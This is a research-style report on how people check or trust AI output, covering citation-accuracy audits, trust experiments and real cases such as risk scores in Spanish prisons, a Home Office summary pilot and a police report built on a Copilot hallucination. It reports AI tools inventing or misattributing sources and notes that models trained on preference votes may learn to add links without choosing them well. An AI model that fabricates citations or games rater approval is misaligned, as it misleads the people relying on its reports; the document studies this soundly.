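People may question AI output even less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. Anthropic used its own models to classify them. In 12.3 per cent of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations and were 14.5 percentage points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

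Anthropic's data are only weak evidence that polish itself makes people less critical. A programmer can test code by running it, and someone who asks for a page layout may care more about its appearance than its facts. Anthropic mentions both possibilities and adds that, outside the chat, users may check the work or show it to a colleague. Users who revised Claude's work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who did not, but a longer conversation also gives them more chances to do so.

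Questioning the model does not count as verification. One participant kept asking for references and kept getting invented ones. Questioning can still be useful if it leads to something the user can check outside the model, such as the page number one chatbot gave for a quotation in an uploaded paper.

Some of the academics compared answers from two chatbots, and one academic was reassured when ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers. Asking a second model is a more independent check than asking the first one twice, but different models can fail on the same question. For example, three newer models all missed the hardest of the film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used.

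Looking for a second page is closer to real verification. In Pew's data, people clicked on ordinary results in 8 per cent of visits. Some of those clicks may have been attempts to find a second page, but such attempts cannot have been common. The second page also has to be independent. If the manager finds another website that praises supplier B's safety record, it may have copied the same press release. Several academics searched Google Scholar to see whether a reference existed, which exposes an invented paper but not a real one that the tool has misdescribed.

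People may also have doubts and do nothing about them. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who inserted plausible errors into a chatbot's responses while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. The participants who relied on the chatbot most tended to copy whole paragraphs, skip reading the task at the start and return to it repeatedly for help. Some of them hesitated over the false information and then accepted it.

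### What makes people check more

People seem more likely to check AI output after encountering an error. Academics who had previously come across invented references were more likely to look up new ones, and Shaw and Nave's participants overrode more wrong answers when they received payment and feedback. Shaw and Nave's experiment is the stronger evidence, although it measured how often people overrode answers rather than whether they checked them.

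A successful check can lead people to check less. One academic in the think-aloud study had received inaccurate quotations before, so she looked up a quotation in the paper the chatbot had summarised. It was essentially correct, and she did not look up the next two. If a tool gets 19 out of 20 quotations right, a single spot check will nearly always be reassuring, even when the next quotation is wrong. Reeves reports a similar pattern among frequent users. About a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode once a month finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40 per cent of daily users. But people who are easily satisfied with its answers may also be more likely to use it daily, so this does not show that habit makes people check less.

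Distrust does not reliably lead people to check either. In the Ipsos survey, about a third of people felt no need to click when they completely distrusted the source, the same proportion as when they completely trusted it. Someone who has already dismissed an answer has little reason to investigate it. Fang and colleagues found that reviewers who considered citations more trustworthy reported checking more of them, perhaps because people who think citations matter also expect authors to cite carefully.

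The academics' expertise often led them to start checking when something clashed with what they knew, but it also led them to accept statements when they recognised an author or a concept. Among the peer reviewers, reviewing experience had no measurable relationship with how much they checked. In the CoSLR study, 30.0 per cent of researchers and 43.5 per cent of the others gave the two highest trust ratings, a difference that could be due to chance with so few people. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a survey of office workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people who were confident in their own ability to do a task reported more critical thinking, and people who were confident in the AI reported less. This evidence all comes from self-reports or a handful of observations, so it gives little basis for assuming that an expert will check.

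Researchers say they check more when the stakes are higher. Several of the academics insisted on verifying anything they would publish, and the peer reviewers reported checking citations for methods more thoroughly than citations for background. But some of those academics were describing checks they planned to make later, and the reviewers were rating their own diligence. None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed gave people both high-risk and low-risk subjects and compared how closely they checked the answers. Studies that used medical questions, for instance, used no other kind, so they could not show whether the subject made people more careful.

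## Can the cited sources be relied on, and what do they do to trust?

Even if the purchasing manager opens every link in her report, the links help her only if they offer citation support, meaning that the cited source exists and contains what the output attributes to it. Auditors have found that AI tools often fail to provide this. People also tend to trust an answer more when it has links, even if they never open them.

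### Four ways a citation can fail

A cited source may not exist. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, supposedly published in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. Xu and colleagues searched the major bibliographic databases and found no such article. The names are common and the title is plausible, so a reader would have to search for the article to notice the problem.

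A cited source may exist but not support the claim. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's main news every day for a month, with a link for each story. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, Grok told him that the mother of a missing toddler had abandoned the girl beside a highway to go on holiday. No news outlet had reported this.

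A cited source may support only a weaker claim than the one the tool makes. ChatGPT told Roy that an incident north of Quebec had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas", but the article mentioned no debate. Errors like this are easy to miss because a reader who opens the link finds the right event in the right place. A summary of the arthritis claim would have the same fault if it cited the doctor's letter as evidence that the claimant has bad days most of the week, when the doctor wrote only that bad days are common with her condition.

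Finally, the output may represent a source accurately, but the source itself may be poor or one-sided. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) gives an example in its headline. The equivalent in the manager's report would be a claim about supplier B's safety based on supplier B's own brochure.

### How often each failure occurs

Language models invent a lot of references when they write them from memory. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and searched for each title in databases and on the web. Of about 332,000 references, 50.3 per cent were invalid. The rate was 14.2 per cent for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1, 21.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9 per cent for GPT-5, 59.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94.9 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It also rose with the stated publication date, from 27.6 per cent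 for references dated 2000 to 98.8 per cent for those dated 2025, probably because the models had seen little or nothing published that recently.

Few people ask for references in bulk like this, and Xu and colleagues treat the rates as a baseline, not an estimate for ordinary use. They also turned on web search, which made no consistent difference, but the intermediary service they used may not have activated the models' full search tools.

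Tools built around search invent far fewer sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that eight models with web search invented 4.8 per cent of the web addresses they cited, compared with 10.7 per cent for two deep research tools. OpenAI's deep research tool gave an average of 41 addresses per question and invented 3.5 per cent of them, or one or two per report. Google's, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave an average of 113. If both tools answered the same number of questions, Google's must have invented about 13 per cent of its addresses, or about 15 per report. Including real pages that had since disappeared, 16.2 per cent of the two tools' addresses did not work.

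AI tools can cite real papers that do not fully support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three recent models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, on biomedical research questions. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, though GLM-5.1 invented some identifiers, mostly for clinical trials. Of the 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4 per cent supported the claim, 46.7 per cent supported it partly and 15.9 per cent pointed to the wrong paper. The partly supported claims include the kind of overstatement that Roy found in ChatGPT's road-safety story. A language model judged the support, and when a different model was used, the share of wrong papers fell to 10.6 per cent.

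Roy's results for news were worse. The chatbots gave him 839 links, of which only 311 led to an article. The summary fully matched the article in 142 of those cases, or 17 per cent of all the links. Most of the other links were incomplete, broken or invented, though some led to lobby groups or to government pages, which can be good sources.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a much larger test in 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*, they found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31 per cent and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση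 από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* reports that 76 per cent of Gemini's answers in the study had significant problems, more than double the rate of any other tool, and attributes this mainly to its poor handling of sources. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish research body repeated the test and presented similar results in January 2026.

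Broadcasters compete with chatbots for their audience, so they may have judged strictly. The 31 per cent covers both missing and false attributions, so it is hard to compare with the figures for citations that fail.

Poorly chosen sources are the hardest to count, because someone has to decide what a good choice would have been. *BizSage* (2026) checked whether the papers that research tools cited were at least on the right subject. One tool, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five references in 20 literature surveys, but about 40 per cent of its real references came from unrelated fields. A competing tool's developers ran the audit, and their own tool did best, with no invented references among 894. Even so, a program that only checks whether references exist would have given InternAgent-1.5 a good score.

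### How DeepTRACE scores a report

The most detailed audit of commercial research tools is *DeepTRACE*, a paper that Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They put 303 questions to the public websites of several AI search and research tools. Of these, 168 were about controversial subjects, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied the other 135.

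Their software splits each answer into separate statements and marks which are relevant to the question, so that "That's a great question!" does not count as an unsupported claim. It records which sources each statement cites and downloads the full text of every source listed. The team left out the roughly 15 per cent of pages that were unavailable or behind a paywall. GPT-5 then assesses whether each source supports each statement, even if the statement doesn't cite that source.

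Suppose the manager's report contains four relevant statements about supplier B and lists three sources: a public register of certificates (1), a newspaper article (2) and the supplier's own website (3).

| Statement | Cited source | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| It holds a safety certificate | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| It has had no recalls since 2022 | 1 | 2 |
| Its warehouse passed a fire inspection | 3 | None |
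| Its sales grew last year | 2 | 2 and 3 |

*Citation accuracy* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Here it is 2 out of 4, or 50 per cent, because only the citations for the certificate and the sales figure are right. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of all possible supporting links that the report includes. The last column contains five, and the report includes two, or 40 per cent. The share of *unsupported statements* is 1 out of 4, or 25 per cent, because only the statement about the fire inspection has no support in any source.

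The statement about recalls shows why the measures differ. The newspaper article supports it, but the manager would find nothing about recalls in the register. The certificate also counts as supported by the supplier's own website, because the method does not test whether sources are right.

The results date from 27 August 2025.

| Tool | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers |
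|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI search** | | | | |
| You.com | 68.3% | 24.4% | 30.8% | 51.6% |
| Bing Copilot | 65.8% | 20.5% | 23.1% | 48.7% |
| Perplexity | 49.0% | 23.0% | 31.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.5 | 39.8% | 23.8% | 47.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| **Deep research** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
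| You.com ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% | 62.9% | 0.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

In deep research mode, 79.1 per cent of GPT-5's citations were accurate, compared with only 31.4 per cent in ordinary web search, so a model's name is a poor guide to how reliable its links will be. A long source list doesn't guarantee accurate citations either. You.com's ARI mode listed an average of 199 sources per answer, but only 39.3 per cent of its citations were accurate. You.com's deep research mode listed 57 sources and never cited two thirds of them.

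Some of the figures for unsupported statements are hard to believe. The paper says that a Perplexity research report contained, on average, about six citations, of which three or four were accurate. It also says that each report contained about seven relevant statements, 97.5 per cent of them unsupported, which works out at one supported statement in every six reports. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the software had marked as irrelevant. The paper also gives GPT-5's deep research exactly 87.5 per cent on three different measures and 12.5 per cent on a fourth, which may be a mistake. It gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3 per cent in one place and 40.3 per cent in another.

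The citation accuracy figures are probably a safer guide, since they do not depend on which statements count as relevant, though they still rely on GPT-5's judgement. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had people repeat 100 of its checks, and the human verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with GPT-5's, which the researchers call moderate agreement. The companies have also changed their tools since August 2025, so the table is better evidence of how much tools can differ than of which one to use now.

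The last column covers only the controversial questions. An answer counts as one-sided if it contains no statement supporting one of the sides. The questions were leading, and GPT-5's deep research argued whichever side the question favored. Someone who asks why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels has, in a sense, requested one side. A manager who asks why supplier B is the safest may therefore get a report that has accurate citations throughout but contains no evidence against supplier B.

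Deep research tools did give more cautious answers. Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided, highly confident answers to 81.6 per cent of the controversial questions, compared with 5.6 per cent for its deep research.

### Invented references in published papers

References in published research go through an author and usually several reviewers. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 whose titles did not closely match any known work, and 16 research assistants searched for these by hand for about a month. They confirmed 739 as invalid. Of these, 603 could not be traced, and the rest had errors such as a wrong title.

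The invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07 per cent of the total. The share averaged 0.89 per cent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 per cent in 2025. The rise fits the spread of AI writing tools, but Xu and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused it, and some untraceable references are older than these tools. For example, one paper from 2022 cites a 2021 conference article whose title does not appear in the proceedings. The most common invalid reference, which gives the wrong title for a real paper, appears in 16 papers. It probably spread from a "cite" button on OpenReview, a peer-review website, that returned that title.

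About one in 3,000 published references was invalid, compared with half of those that the 13 models produced on request. Either authors rarely take references straight from a model's memory, or they catch nearly all the invented ones. However, the check compared only titles, so it would have counted a reference to a real paper as valid even if the paper did not support the author's claim.

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and received 94 usable responses. Of the respondents, 41.5 per cent said they copied reference entries without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 17.3 per cent had cited papers the AI suggested without reading them. There were only 30 reviewers, of whom 76.7 per cent did not check references thoroughly and 80.0 per cent had never suspected a fake one. Copying an entry unchecked is less serious than it sounds, since an author may have read the paper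 carefully and relied on a database only for the reference details.

The team also tested whether AI could check references. They showed each of the 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked which were valid. The models were right 38 per cent of the time on average, worse than guessing. These were difficult cases from the published papers, and the models may not have had full use of web search. Still, if a manager asks a chatbot whether her report's sources are real, a yes is weak evidence that they are.

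### What citations do to readers

Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested how citations affect trust when people ask their own questions (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*). In March 2024, about 300 people each asked ten questions on a website that passed them to ChatGPT and returned answers of up to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw citations taken from the top results of a web search for the answer, while others saw links from other participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might cite a page about sales software.

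People trusted answers with citations more, and five citations had no measurably greater effect than one. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8 per cent. A check meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address. This takes much less effort than reading a source, which may explain why people did it more often than Google users click on the sources of AI summaries.

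Random and relevant citations both appeared as a number in brackets, so participants could not tell them apart until they saw the address. The lower trust in random citations must therefore have come from people who checked, some of whom presumably became suspicious of later answers too. When people checked a random citation, the extra trust largely disappeared: their average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who checked also trusted the answers less in general, but some of them probably checked because they already had doubts.

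Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control. Some saw the answers with links and some without, and some of the links were broken or invented. Links increased trust and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones. The effect was clearest for the questions about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and whether AI will replace jobs, and there was no significant increase in trust for the other six.

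The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether bad citations persuade as well as good ones. One likely reason is that Ding and colleagues' random links were usually about a different subject, which was obvious from the address, whereas an invented address for an article on inflation looks much like a real one.

Both experiments measured the trust people reported. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looked at choices instead. People asked a question on the project's website, saw answers from two unnamed AI search tools and voted for the better one. The team collected about 12,000 votes in spring 2025 and used a statistical model to estimate how features of an answer affected its chance of winning. Answers with more citations tended to win. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one with a lead of one standard deviation in citations would have about a 55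 per cent chance of winning, up from 50.

Miroyan and colleagues then used a language model to check about 800 conversations for whether the cited pages supported the claims. Citations that supported a claim had a coefficient of 0.285 in the statistical model, and irrelevant citations had one of 0.273. In an otherwise even contest, either coefficient corresponds to about a 57 per cent chance of winning. They stress that these are correlations. An answer with many links may also be better researched in ways that voters notice.

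Researchers seem less impressed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025) used the same kind of vote to compare answers to scientific questions, and its expert users clearly preferred citations that matched the claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of these votes by 102 researchers, who had access to the cited sources. After controlling for length and content, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. But expertise does not always have this effect. *OmniScientist* (2025), which also asked people to vote on scientific answers, describes a literature review for which the number of citations was "almost decisive".

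Familiar sources may affect trust more than the number of sources. Reeves (2026) reports in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* that people judge an AI answer partly by the publishers it names. Reeves represents publishers, who have an interest in this finding. If it is correct, a false claim gains trust when it links to a respected newspaper, even if the newspaper's journalists never made that claim.

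### Do citations help people check, or replace checking?

One view is that citations make checking possible. A manager who reads that supplier B has had no recalls can go to the cited source instead of starting her own search. Li and Aral's experiment gives this view some support, since people who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw the same text without links.

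Links also let a reader test a report without checking all of it. Suppose the manager opens three citations at random. If 79 per cent of the citations are accurate, as in GPT-5's deep research, she has a 51 per cent chance (1 − 0.79³) of finding at least one bad one. If only 31 per cent are accurate, as in GPT-5's web search, the chance rises to 97 per cent. This assumes that bad citations are spread evenly through the reports and that she recognises one when she sees it. The check takes a few minutes, and she could not do it with an uncited answer.

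The opposing view is that people take citations as a sign that they don't need to check. The best evidence is that in Li and Aral's study, invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. If many participants had opened the invalid links and cared about what they found, those links should have raised trust less. The extra clicks therefore did little to protect people from bad sources.

The two views are compatible because they describe different readers. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, citations worked as intended for people who looked at them, and random ones no longer made answers seem more reliable. But nobody looked at the citations on nine out of ten answers, where they could only make the answer seem more reliable. The second view seems closer to the truth for most readers most of the time. A manager who accepts a report because it has 40 links, but opens none of them, is relying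 on the tool as much as if the report had no links, though she probably feels that she is relying on the sources.

Her confidence may be justified. A tool that has to find a source for each claim may make fewer mistakes than one that answers without looking anything up. If so, links are a reason to trust an answer even if nobody opens them. How strong a reason they are depends on the tool, and a reader who opens none of them cannot tell whether four fifths or one third of the citations are accurate.

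Readers' preferences may also affect how often citations are accurate. Hou and colleagues note that developers train language models on votes between pairs of answers. If members of the public cast those votes and reward irrelevant links almost as much as supporting ones, a model could learn to add links without learning to choose them well. This would be less likely if the votes came from researchers who had the sources in front of them.

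Even with better citations, the manager would still not learn about the warehouse fire. The audits check only whether sources support the statements in a report, so a report that omits the fire can get full marks for citation accuracy.

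## What does reliance look like outside the laboratory?

Employers rarely know which advice was wrong or what their staff would have decided without the tool, so evidence from workplaces is patchier than evidence from experiments. A few public bodies have published how often staff depart from a risk score. There is also one very large study of chatbot conversations and a government trial of AI summaries. Most of the remaining evidence comes from failures that somebody noticed.

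### Override rates in prisons, police stations and job centres

The most cited figures come from Spain and concern statistical risk scores that are much older than chatbots. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, how likely a prisoner is to commit another violent offence. Staff interview prisoners every six months and rate up to 43 risk factors, and a fixed formula turns the ratings into a risk level of low, medium or high. About 100 staff called validators then accept or change the result.

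In Catalonia, an algorithm called RisCanvi helps decide whether inmates are paroled. Staff had contradicted it in only 3.2 per cent of 89,638 uses since 2009, according to a December 2021 report in the newspaper *La Vanguardia* cited by Telos, a Spanish magazine on technology and society. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a Catalan justice official says that the algorithm's result matches the validators' own "in 95% of cases, if not more".

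VioGén, which Spanish police have used since 2007, scores the risk that a man who has abused a woman will attack her again. A 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure, and Spanish officials gave it to the *New York Times* in 2024, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Both may be repeating the 2014 result, so the three sources shouldn't count as separate measurements.

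Eticas concludes from the 95 per cent figure that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. An override rate alone cannot show that, because officers might have chosen the same score on their own. These tools also have features that make their override rates harder to interpret.

The prison staff who use RisCanvi also supply its inputs. A psychologist who thinks a man is dangerous can give him worse ratings on the factors that call for judgement, and the formula's result will then match her view. Some of the 97 per cent agreement between staff and tool may therefore reflect the staff's influence on RisCanvi rather than its influence on them.

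The risk level is also only one part of the decision. The Catalan official told AlgorithmWatch that a low-risk prisoner may still be kept in and a high-risk one may still get out. The 3.2 per cent figure covers changes to the level, so it doesn't measure how often staff refused leave to a low-risk prisoner. In VioGén the score matters more directly, because each level comes with its own package of protection, and an officer's decision to keep a low score therefore largely determines what happens next. Telos, citing the *New York Times*, reports that 247 women died in attacks after police had assessed them with VioGén, and that 55 of them had a low rating and received no protection.

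High agreement doesn't show that a tool is accurate either. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi for the Catalan government, found that the full version had rated as high risk only 28 per cent of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently, along with 10 per cent of those who did not. The audit is harsh in counting a medium rating as a miss, and even a low rating can be reasonable on the evidence when the prisoner later commits a crime. But staff accepted nearly all of the tool's results, so they must have accepted many of the misses. The 3.2 per cent override rate doesn't show whether the overrides made the ratings more accurate. If the prison records keep both the formula's level and the validator's, Catalonia could check which better predicted reoffending.

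Staff may also accept a score they doubt. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) attributes the high acceptance in both Spanish systems largely to fear of blame. An official who overrides the software has to justify it in writing and is solely responsible if the prisoner then commits a crime. If the official follows the software and it is wrong, the mistake looks like a flaw in the protocol. Martínez Cristóbal draws on audits and theories of bureaucracy rather than interviews with officials, so this explanation is a hypothesis. If fear of blame is the main reason, most overrides should raise the risk level, because a prisoner who is kept inside unnecessarily seldom makes the news.

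Polish job centres are a clearer example of staff applying a tool they thought little of. They sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, part of the data came from a computer-based interview, where even the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 set answers. An algorithm then assigned the profile. About 2 per cent of people got the first profile, 65 per cent the second and 33 per cent the third, which gave the least chance of assistance.

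AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The government planned to scrap the system, but until it did, the profile continued to determine people's options. The job centres therefore relied on a tool they had little faith in.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

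These scores came from official systems that staff had to use. But people choose to use chatbots, and the companies that run them can see what they ask. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They looked for conversations that could "disempower" someone, who might form false beliefs, hand moral judgements to the AI, or let it take over actions that ought to express their own values. A small language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, "severe" meant the user outsourced many decisions across different parts of life.

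These ratings describe a potential, because a transcript seldom shows a person's values or what they did afterwards. In conversations rated moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the potential had become real, such as regret over sending a message Claude had written.

| What the AI could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
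| Value judgements | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Actions | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations make up that 0.018 per cent. Ratings varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate rating, compared with about 5 per cent on health and under 1 per cent on software development, which made up around 40 per cent of all use.

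Some users came close to delegating what they said to a romantic partner, asking Claude for messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a single conversation. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. The users appeared to send them with little or no change. Some people who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

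Sharma and colleagues were looking for personal, value-laden decisions, so the table doesn't show that fewer than one person in a thousand delegates decisions to a chatbot. If the purchasing manager asked Claude to rank three suppliers and signed with the winner, the conversation would probably be rated "none", because choosing a supplier is not that kind of decision. The rates also can't be compared with the roughly 80 per cent of wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants adopted. That figure is a share of the occasions on which people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, whereas Sharma and colleagues' percentages are shares of all conversations, many of which contain no decision or no error.

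Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. Most people act after they close the chat, and someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to come back and tell Claude. The first model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

The ratings of potential could be wrong in the other direction. More than 95 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass it on all but the severe ones. Because severe cases are so rare, even a few false alarms could greatly inflate the rate. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, two thirds of the figure for beliefs.

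Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had sent feedback. The share rated at least moderate seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may reflect a change in who sends feedback. Users gave conversations rated at least moderate a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that tracked only approval ratings would not notice that people were delegating too much.

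### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has tested a language model that condenses asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims, a close real-life counterpart to the arthritis example. The minister Alex Norris gave Parliament the main result in a written answer in March (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). Officials with the tool took 23 minutes less to review a transcript than a comparison group, a reduction of 32 per cent, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. A companion tool that searches and summarises policy on particular countries saved 37 minutes per case.

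Technical specialists reviewed every summary before the pilot used it and found that 9 per cent were inaccurate or had information missing, according to another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. They removed these summaries, and the cases went ahead in the usual way. Of the officials who received the remaining summaries, 23 per cent were not fully confident in them. According to EIN, an information service on immigration law, the Home Office found no apparent effect on the quality of decisions, but noted that the summaries gave no references to their source.

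The finding on quality is less reassuring than it sounds, because the specialists had already removed the faulty summaries. The pilot tested what officials do with good summaries and could not show whether they would notice a bad one. If the Home Office used the tool on 1,000 claims without this inspection, and the error rate stayed the same, about 90 officials would start from a faulty summary. If it kept the inspection, the specialists' time would offset part of the saving. The summaries also lack references, which slows officials' own checks, because anyone who doubts a sentence has to search the transcript for its source.

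In April, Norris told Parliament that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that it is "an aid to case working". That fairly describes who holds the formal power, but a summary can determine the outcome of a claim without recommending anything, as the one without the arthritis diary did. The Home Office had not yet rolled out the tool at the time of the answer on error rates.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

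In the experiments, the person who consulted the chatbot also made the decision. In large organisations, a chatbot's output may pass through several people before somebody signs off on the decision, and that person may never have seen the question the chatbot was asked.

In April 2025 the US National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research and public projects, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. According to SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan, the cancellations departed from the agency's usual review. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, ordered a search of Biden-era grants for links to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology".

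A former DOGE employee testified that he had used ChatGPT to identify grants related to DEI. According to the Miami Herald, he said that he had not defined DEI in his prompts and did not know what definition ChatGPT had applied. The results went into a spreadsheet with recommendations from the agency's own staff, who knew the grants. DOGE officials therefore had informed views available, and they could also have read the applications.

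Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, sent the letters telling recipients they had lost their grants. But Judge Colleen McMahon found that the DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, McDonald had formal authority and DOGE had real authority.

The recipients and their associations sued, and McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026. In a 143-page opinion, she held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that the law governing the agency did not authorise them (Bloomberg Government, *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, 2026). She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations.

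The government had argued that if anyone had sorted grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* quotes Judge McMahon calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She rejected the argument because using ChatGPT did not excuse what the government had done. The court therefore attributed the classifications to the officials who had asked for them and acted on them.

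ChatGPT's effect on the outcome is harder to judge. The officials had chosen their purpose before using it, and they would presumably have cancelled many grants even with a keyword search instead. ChatGPT influenced which grants went onto the list. Because the employee left DEI undefined, the selection also depended partly on ChatGPT's interpretation of the term. A researcher could estimate the effect of this by running the same grant descriptions again with two or three reasonable definitions. If a grant's classification changed, ChatGPT's interpretation may have been decisive, unless the agency's staff had also recommended ending that grant.

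Checking the output more closely would not have fixed the decision, because the problem was mostly the question being asked. There is no agreed answer to whether a history project "relates to DEI", and even a list that applied the government's own definition perfectly would have sorted grants by viewpoint.

### West Midlands Police and the match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting supporters. West Midlands Police had recommended this to the city's Safety Advisory Group, a committee that advises the council on safety at sports grounds. The group agreed on 16 October. After heavy public criticism it arranged to reconsider the matter on 24 October, and its chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing.

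The police report listed a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in Britain, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, traces the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot. One person Cooke's team interviewed called it "an AI hallucination".

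Anyone who looked at a list of West Ham's results would have found the error in a minute, and several people had the chance. The commander who wrote the report had approval from the most senior level of the force. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure, but Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed it and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. The Safety Advisory Group, whose chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", could also have checked.

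The false match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report. Most of the others exaggerated disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Dutch officers deployed | 1,200, according to Dutch commanders, who had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
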